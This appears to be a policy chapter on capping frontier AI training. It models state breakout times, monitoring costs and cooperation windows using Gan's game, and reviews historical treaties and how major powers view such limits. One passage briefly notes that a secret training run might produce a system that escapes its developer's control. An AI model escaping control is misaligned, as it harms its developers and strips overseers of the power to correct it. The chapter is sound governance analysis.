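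The chapter also describes a proposal that resembles a world of many developers at a common ceiling. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell suggested that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that they could still deter each other. Kenneth Waltz, who defended the spread of actual weapons, rejected this idea because he expected the ability to rebuild to cause instability. Supporters of a multipolar frontier therefore can't cite Waltz in support of a world in which many states could build a prohibited AI model but none has.

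### What an AI breakout would need

An AI breakout needs chips, skilled staff and training methods. A permitted model could also help to build the prohibited one, an advantage that a nuclear breakout lacks.

| Nuclear programme | AI programme | What a late entrant gains by reaching the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material and the plants that make it | Chips and data centres | Enough for one permitted run, which may be few |
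| Weapons scientists | Researchers and engineers | A team with experience of large runs |
| Weapon designs | Training methods and code | Methods close to the leaders' |
| No close equivalent | A ceiling-level model | An assistant whose usefulness grows with the ceiling |

Hardware alone gives some late entrants very little head start. At the chip speed used earlier, a developer with just enough chips to train at 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would need 27 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. China's whole stock, if every chip matched an H100, could do it in less than a month. Under a low ceiling, a state's head start therefore depends far more on its total stock of chips than on whether it has reached the ceiling.

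The higher the ceiling, the more a permitted model would help a state break the agreement. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, which applies the idea of a response window to AI, the same compute produces research ten times as fast with AI that surpasses human scientists as with AI that can only automate programming. Scher and colleagues' ceiling would at first rule out large new models of either kind. Plan A would eventually permit the stronger kind, and a state that took such a model out of its guarded data centre could begin a breakout with far fewer people.

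### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, people disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and uncertain.

Several of these differences make breakout time harder to estimate. A nuclear inspector can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce a decisive AI model, and the amount falls as methods improve. A state can have civilian reasons to own a million AI chips, so other states learn little about its intentions by counting them. A violator whose first secret training run failed could also try again with the same chips.

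A nuclear breakout produces a weapon that its owner can probably control, whereas an AI breakout might produce a system that escapes control and harms the violator too. This danger gives a state a reason not to break out only if the state believes in it, so two governments with the same chips and the same model could behave very differently.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts for strategic problems and can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Breakout time is one such concept, but an AI agreement cannot simply borrow the one-year target from the Iran deal.

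### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to stop making their AI more capable. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Its own research speeds up as it gets more chips. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In a simple version with a constant speed of research, the catch-up time is

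T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's own progress per month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

For example, suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and four-fifths from diffusion. In the first month after the leader stops, it closes a sixth of the gap, 1/30 through its own research and 4/30 through diffusion. The formula gives a catch-up time of 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months. This is twice the original lag because the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up.

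In Gan's full example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan calculated this share from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it.

### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep their AI at the same level but continue adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. The later a follower starts cheating, the less time it can therefore take to catch up. After 24 months, its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74, although the visible gap has not changed.

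Whether a country gains by cheating depends on its chance of being caught in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out and the other does not find out in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating and complying therefore have the same expected payoff when the chance of timely discovery is about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

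Keeping the chance of discovery at 32% takes more monitoring as the window shrinks. If inspections would reveal a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w. Each country pays 27 × m for monitoring and will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains when both comply instead of racing. The highest affordable rate is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At this rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

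| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed (per month) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0 at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring would let cooperation last until month 31.8. If the leader needed one month to restart after discovering a breakout, cooperation would end at month 14.8, and if it needed two, at month 10.9.

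The minimum rate of monitoring is only high enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, and a country that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. A government might want much better protection. To hold a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start, the countries would need a rate of ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month, about three and a half times what they are willing to pay for.

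Growth in the chip stock drives the decline. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the countries stopped adding chips that could train frontier models, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. A cap on individual training runs does not stop the shrinking, and better methods could shorten the window further. The proposal to make only inference chips would therefore help preserve the response window as well as simplify inspections.

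### Rivals that have caught up

A follower with more compute of its own relies less on diffusion, so it slows down less as it closes the gap. If it is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country in Gan's example would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but Gan's formulas imply that it would last only about five months.

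Once a late entrant has fully caught up, it overtakes the leader as soon as it makes any secret progress. The important question is then how large a lead it needs before that lead becomes decisive. Gan measures this as Δ, the progress that a programme at full speed would make in the first Δ months after the date of the pause. Because research speed doubles every 12 months, his formula for the window d months into the pause can be written as

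window = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

If a 12-month lead is decisive, 2^(Δ/12) is 2. After a year of the pause, 2^(−d/12) is one half, so the window is 12 × log₂(1.5), or about seven months. A cheat can make a year's progress in that time because it starts with twice the research speed it had a year earlier. The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 12.4, so cooperation ends then.

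| Relation between the two countries | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation ends at month |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never begins |
| Equal, with an 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |
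| Equal, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, with a 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never begins |

These figures seem to support keeping late entrants behind, but part of the difference comes from how Gan treats the leader. The main example fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation with the six-month gap also ends at month 12.4, because the gap protects only the leader. Cooperation lasts until month 18.9, as in the main example, only if the leader would need to advance by at least about 15.5 months of progress to gain a decisive lead. With that threshold, an agreement between equals would last just as long.

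### How a lasting gap can shorten an agreement

A follower also compares complying with what it could expect from an open race. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the future at stake in the race. A follower that had been kept behind would probably expect less. If it expected 45%, its payoff from mutual compliance would fall to 2.32 and its payoff from racing to 0.88, but a successful breakout would still be worth 3.2. It would therefore have less to lose by cheating and would pay less for monitoring. The critical window would rise from 6.89 months to 8.94, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the follower expected only 40%, cooperation would end at month 2.9, compared with month 12.4 between equals when a decisive lead is 12 months.

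This matters for policies meant to preserve a lead. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at the leading labs, would lengthen the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. But if the same policies convinced the follower that its share had fallen from 50% to 40%, the critical window would grow by more than four months. The follower would need longer to catch up, but it would be so much more tempted to cheat that the agreement would be weaker overall.

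Gan does not link the size of the gap to the follower's expected share, so the model cannot show which effect is usually stronger. The model does show that the leader cannot judge an agreement's stability by its lead alone.

### Matched safety research

The countries could make the agreement last longer by doing equal amounts of safety research and verifying both the research and the pause. In Gan's main scenario, the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the follower matched the leader's rate during a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%.

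In the separate game that determines when cooperation ends, Gan starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries comply. A cut of the same proportion lowers this to 6.8%. The payoff from complying then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The gain remains as long as checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

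Under the formula above, the same cut between equal countries with a decisive lead of 12 months would extend cooperation from month 12.4 to about month 17. So safety conditions for late entrants could give the others a stronger reason to stay in the agreement, as well as reducing accidents.

The follower's safety matters even more if the danger continues after the leader reaches its goal. For the low estimates, Gan assumes that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists can end the danger from the other country's programme. On this assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme runs to completion, the pause cuts it only from 99% to 79%.

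### How far to trust the dates

Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative. He has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and changing those assumptions moves every date. The more reliable result is that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window during a pause, whatever the window's exact length.

Another assumption in the model is that a temporary lead is useful in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start while the leader waits 36 months overtakes the leader's frozen AI. But the leader restarts with more compute and still reaches the final level of capability first. This breakout would fail if only the first to reach that level gained a decisive advantage, but it would succeed if the follower could use its temporary lead to disable the leader's data centres, for instance.

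A third assumption is that the country that discovers a breakout will restart its own programme. This threat is believable only if racing is better for that country than waiting. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe if both race at 40% in the game, but at 80% in his main scenario. At 80%, the leader would rather let the other country cheat than race too. No amount of monitoring would then deter the follower, because getting caught would have no consequences. Safety research during the pause would eventually make racing less dangerous and the threat believable again, so cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

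Governments could avoid this trap with responses other than racing, such as sanctions, switching off chips or the physical disruption that Scher and colleagues propose as a last resort. Gan's game includes none of these. Such responses would be especially valuable to people who think that racing would probably be fatal, since they have the least reason to respond to a violation by committing their own.

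### Adding a third country

Gan models only two countries, but catch-up would let more reach the frontier. One way to extend his game is to assume three equal countries would each get a third of the control in an open race, and keep his other values. Mutual compliance would then be worth 1.9 to each country, racing 0.6, and a successful breakout still 3.2. The critical window would be about 14.4 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so cooperation could not begin. A country that caught another cheating would also gain nothing by restarting, because racing and waiting would both be worth 0.6.

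This happens because each extra rival shrinks a country's share under compliance but not the prize for cheating successfully. A three-way race might also be more dangerous than a two-way one, which would make compliance more valuable but the threat to restart the race even less believable.

The cost of monitoring would depend on whether the countries worked together. If each had to watch two others separately, its cost would double, and Gan's two-country agreement cannot begin at that cost. If they trusted a joint inspectorate and shared its findings, the cost for each country might hardly change. A third country could also make it less clear who should respond to a violation. Restarting is expensive, so each country might wait for another to do it.

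Late entrants would rarely have equal compute, however. By Miailhe's figures, the European Union has about a fifteenth of American computing capacity. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a European programme would progress at about 26% of the American speed. If it had reached the same capability and needed a lead of 12 months to be decisive, the same reasoning gives a window of about 27 months at the start, compared with 12 for a breakout by the United States. After two years of growth in chips, Europe's window would still be almost 12 months, while the American one would be under four.

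A small late entrant with a ceiling-level model adds much less breakout risk than a large one, and less than the leader. It could still raise the risk by pooling its chips with another state, selling its model to a state with more chips, or finding a much more efficient method. But if breakout is the main concern, there is more reason to limit who accumulates chips than who trains at the ceiling.

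### Leaving the agreement openly

A member could also give notice and leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how long that notice should be under a compute cap signed by the NATO countries and China. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, which had been far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state.

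The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so bringing late entrants into the agreement would remove his main reason for an exit clause.

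His estimate assumes a high ceiling, at which a training run needs about as much compute as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, an outside state could put the necessary 2,900 chips in an existing building, and four months might be too long for members to wait. But a short notice period would give the remaining members less time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence.

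The notice period should not apply to a member responding to a proven violation. In Gan's main example, a four-month delay before the leader could restart would raise the catch-up time needed for deterrence from 6.89 months to 10.89. Cooperation would then end at about month four instead of month 18.9. An agreement could avoid this by letting members suspend their obligations as soon as inspectors confirm a breach, while requiring notice from members who leave for any other reason.

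Finke proposes a five-year agreement, extendable by two years, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the cap. Five years is much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's examples. To keep the response window open that long, the parties would probably have to limit the growth of their chip stocks, make monitoring much cheaper, or find a response to cheating that does not depend on restarting the race.

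## Whether states would accept a cap that keeps a few ahead

Notice periods and inspections bind only the states that sign. A state kept below the ceiling would have to admit inspectors and give up a technology its rivals already have, so it might refuse to sign and build what it could. Excluding late entrants could then produce the unsupervised developers it was meant to prevent. Whether this happens depends on what the excluded states get in return and what they could build alone.

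### Four earlier cases of unequal rules

Governments have often set one rule for leaders and another for followers. Three treaties and one American export rule did so in different ways.

| Rule | Treatment of those behind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Japan could have 60% of the American or British battleship tonnage | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936 |
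| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states could keep nuclear weapons, and no other member could acquire them | Nearly every state joined, but four nuclear-armed states are outside or claim to have left |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Developing countries could use more ozone-depleting chemicals for ten years | Every UN member joined, and use of the main chemicals almost ended |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Most countries could import only a fixed quota of AI chips | The US government rescinded it in May 2025 |

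The Washington treaty fixed a ranking of naval powers by allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose a building race against a much richer country. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

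Japan therefore probably did better under the treaty than it would have without one. But many of its officers saw the ratio as an insult, and by the mid-1930s they controlled naval policy. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and withdrew. The ratio was not the only cause, since Japan had already invaded Manchuria and quit the League of Nations. A government planning further conquests would probably have withdrawn from a fairer treaty too.

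The naval treaty also contained a close parallel to a cap on individual training runs. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on how many a navy could build. The navies responded by building many cruisers of almost exactly that size, and the parties had to negotiate limits on total cruiser tonnage in 1930.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits nuclear-weapon status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

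India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty discriminated between states. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but this did not stop North Korea from building more weapons.

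Still, the treaty has lasted more than half a century. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so low. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and many other governments never wanted one. Finke argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war also led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive.

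Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not kept their Article VI commitment to pursue disarmament. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans the weapons outright, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Most of the dissatisfied states have still stayed in the NPT. Few of them could easily build a bomb, and they did not have to give up nuclear electricity. By contrast, a state that agreed not to train advanced AI would give up civilian benefits as well as military ones unless somebody supplied it with models.

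Only the Montreal Protocol gave countries that were behind a clear right to catch up, and that right was temporary. Rich countries agreed in 1987 to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s. Under Article 5, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay their cuts for ten years if they stayed below that level.

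This right could have cancelled most of the benefit. China had about 1.1 billion people and India 800 million, so the two countries could have used 570,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, roughly half of world use in 1986. The right also did not persuade them to sign. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Members had also agreed to stop trading CFCs with states that stayed out. Developing countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 2010.

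The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few companies made most CFCs and expected to profit from the substitutes, and better refrigeration gave no country military power. Every country was also phasing out CFCs, so a follower had little reason to build an industry that it would soon have to close. Under an AI cap, countries might keep the right to build up to the ceiling for decades. The nearest equivalent to a substitute chemical would be access to someone else's model.

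The AI Diffusion Framework, a unilateral export rule, would have given the United States and 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes almost none. Most remaining countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have received a basic quota of about 50,000 chips each through 2027, with ways to qualify for more. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group.

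At the chip speed used in earlier examples, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about six days but would need 19 months for a 10^27 FLOP run. The quotas would therefore have allowed catch-up to a low ceiling but made catch-up to a high one very slow.

Two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework. It said the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Chipmakers had also lobbied against it, and a new president had less reason to defend it. Because the quotas never took effect, nobody knows whether the countries in the middle group would have accepted them, bought Chinese chips or smuggled American ones.

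The NPT and the naval limits both froze a ranking of states. They suggest, though two cases cannot prove it, that an unequal agreement can survive resentment from many weak states more easily than from one strong state. Most NPT members could not have built a bomb quickly, but Japan could build battleships, and its departure ended the naval limits for everyone. Under an AI cap, China's position would be much closer to Japan's than to a typical NPT member's.

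### What the major powers say

China has rejected the idea of slowing down while others try to keep it behind. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for pacing AI while tightening chip controls, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

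An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China would have reason to refuse a freeze even without the chip controls. China appears to be closing the gap in models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a freeze now would keep it behind just as its advantages were starting to matter. This argument applies less to a cap that China could catch up to, and Chinese officials were not responding to an offer of that kind. But President Xi Jinping did not agree to any slowdown when he met President Trump in September, although he spoke of keeping AI under human control.

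The leading state has not accepted a cap either. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In September, the two governments discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November.

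China has set up an organisation to help followers develop. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also lists Brazil among the founders. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

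In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Lin described the organisation's work as coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and mentioned no limit on training. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, centres for applying AI in several regions, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are modest offers. If 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send about eight people a year. But Lin announced them without asking for any restraint in return, so an agreement that barred the same countries from ever training large models would have to offer considerably more.

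### Europe, India and other middle powers

European leaders have been more willing to support limits. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing AI in her annual address on 16 September, according to The Brussels Times. The European Union and 20 countries, led by Norway and Finland, then called for measures to control frontier models. The group included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the United Nations to help lead work on a global agreement (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026).

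India has moved towards the American-led group on supply chains. In November it was one of nine partners, including Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. The signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A Chinese spokeswoman responded by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings.

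India's signature is weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap, because a country can help keep chips from smugglers and still insist on its own right to train AI models. Its government does not appear to have taken a public position on a cap. India's refusal to join the NPT suggests that it would object to permanent second-tier status, even in an agreement led by its partners.

Middle powers (countries with some influence but far less AI capacity than the United States or China) mainly want safer models and a say in the rules. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr note that more than 30 political leaders have backed creating an international AI agency. They suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU offer companies access to their combined markets in return for testing and independent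 audits.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly proposed in a message to a UN summit in Barbados in November that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Control over market access gives these states some power over companies that want to sell to them, but much less over a military project that sells nothing.

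At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. He had argued when WAICO began that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI needed to spread faster in the global South. Both goals are compatible with a cap that lets countries use advanced models, but many poorer states may judge the cap mainly by whether it slows that spread.

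### Access in return for not training

The most common compromise is to give late entrants the benefits of advanced AI if they agree not to train their own. These benefits could be money, computing capacity or access to models. The consortium and Intelsat-style plans described earlier both include a version of this compromise.

| Offer | What the late entrant gains | How the promise could fail |
|---|---|---|
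| Use of models | Much of the economic value, without training costs | The supplier ends the service, limits it or raises the price |
| Computing capacity on its territory | A service that is harder to cut off from abroad | The supplier stops repairing chips or updating models |
| A share of revenue | Money to spend on its own priorities | Companies hide profits, or their governments stop the payments |

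Revenue is the simplest of these to share but may not amount to much. Suppose AI companies made profits of $500 billion a year and gave a tenth to the five billion people in the poorest countries. Each person would receive $10 a year. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore asks companies to commit in advance to sharing part of any profits above a very high level. Making the promise early costs them little because few expect to reach that level.

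Most countries would gain more from using a good model than from building their own, since hospitals, schools and businesses could start using it immediately. But a government could not safely use a rival's model to plan its defence, because the supplier might read its questions or change the answers. Access may satisfy a state that wants economic growth, but it is unlikely to satisfy China. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Lee said that neither China nor the United States wants the other to gain a technological chokepoint over it. Renting access to the most capable model the cap allows would give the supplier's country such a chokepoint.

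### Why a late entrant might not believe the promise

A late entrant has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still threaten to build a model. Once the entrant has let its engineers go and sold its chips, the supplier can demand a higher price or a political favour. Even a supplier that makes its promise sincerely may break it ten years later under a different government.

A late entrant to frontier AI could conclude from India's experience with nuclear fuel that a supplier's legislature may change the terms of an agreement. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India provoked a dispute by testing a nuclear device in 1974, after which Congress made such exports conditional on inspections of all India's nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982.

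Owning part of a foreign enrichment company did not guarantee Iran a supply of enriched uranium. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France. It cancelled its fuel contract after the 1979 revolution, later asked for the uranium and did not get it. The share still had financial value, but it did not give Iran control over the French plant. Iranian officials have since used the case to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants.

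AI access has already proved easy to interrupt. The American government ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June 2026 and extended its controls to some overseas data centres in November. A country whose tax office or hospitals relied on such a service would have had little warning.

How much risk of a cut-off a state could tolerate depends on how quickly it could replace a foreign model with its own. Suppose its own model would bring net benefits of 10 units a year and access to a foreign model would bring 12. If a cut-off left the state without any model for three years, it would lose 30 units. The extra two units a year would make up for this only if access lasted at least 15 years on average, which means an annual risk of cut-off below about 7%. If the state could have its own model working within six months, it would lose only five units and could accept an annual risk of up to 40%.

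A state that can train a model is more willing to do without one, because it has that ability in reserve. But the ability is also a form of latency, so other states would get less warning if that state broke the agreement. This is the central difficulty of trading access for restraint.

### Making the promise credible

Access would be more secure if suppliers did not control everything needed to provide it. Plan A would put data centres on the territory of countries that join later, and inference-only chips could make this safer. A country could hold enough of these chips, with an approved model loaded on them, to keep its services running for years after a dispute, while gaining very little ability to train a new model. The stored model would lose value more slowly under a fixed ceiling than under a rising one.

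The International Atomic Energy Agency created a similar reserve for nuclear power. Since 2019 it has owned a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a qualifying state whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. An AI agreement could likewise give a joint body its own chips and the right to run ceiling-level models on them. But the body's copies of the weights would be another target for thieves, and a government could still pressure the body's host country.

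Several suppliers would also help if they were politically independent. If two suppliers each had a 10% annual chance of cutting a country off, and their decisions were unrelated, the chance of both doing so in the same year would be 1%. Two American companies would offer little of this protection because one government could stop both. An American and a Chinese supplier would offer more, but that requires China to be a frontier developer.

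The agreement could also automatically restore a state's right to train if the state lost access without having broken the rules. A supplier would then know that cutting off a customer might create a competitor. This would deter suppliers only if the state kept enough chips and researchers to use the right, or could borrow them from a shared facility. Training time at an international site would be better for security than the state's own stock of chips.

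A promise of funding is more credible when the recipients help control the money. The Montreal Protocol's fund has an executive committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. Any decision put to a vote needs a majority in each group. An AI fund could copy this rule and collect several years of payments in advance, so that one government could not end the benefits by cutting its budget.

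An agreement could also set a date or a safety standard at which exclusion ends. A state that expected to train at the ceiling after ten years would have something to lose by cheating in year eight. The NPT's Article VI shows that a promise to negotiate later is weak. The conditions would therefore need to be in the original text, and an independent body would need to decide when a state had met them.

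### Whose agreement is necessary

The level of the cap largely determines which states must take part for it to work. At 10^27 FLOP, the United States and China are essential. European countries and other middle powers could also become essential if they pooled their facilities. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. A few governments could keep others below a cap this high for some years, even if those others objected.

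Dozens of countries could host a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so if the cap were set there, the parties would need nearly all of them to admit inspectors. Persuading so many states to accept inspection without a right to train would be very hard, and forcing them would be harder. A lower cap therefore strengthens the practical case for letting every member train up to it.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are necessary because of their place in the chip supply chain. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object to its signing as a state. An agreement would probably need a separate arrangement to cover Taiwan's factories.

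Most other countries could not soon train models near a high cap, and the cap could operate without their signatures. But their consent matters for its legitimacy. Finke points out that if great powers can't switch off one another's AI, cheating may mainly damage their reputations. The extent of that damage depends on how other states respond. A government in Africa or the Caribbean that regards the agreement as a cartel has no reason to punish a violator, and might welcome a company that wanted to escape inspection.

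These countries could vote on how to distribute access and money, and have a say in the conditions for ending exclusion. They would not need a veto over the ceiling, and giving them one could make the ceiling impossible to lower in an emergency. China and any other state able to reach the ceiling would want a better offer, because a state that can train its own model has to be offered more than the use of someone else's.
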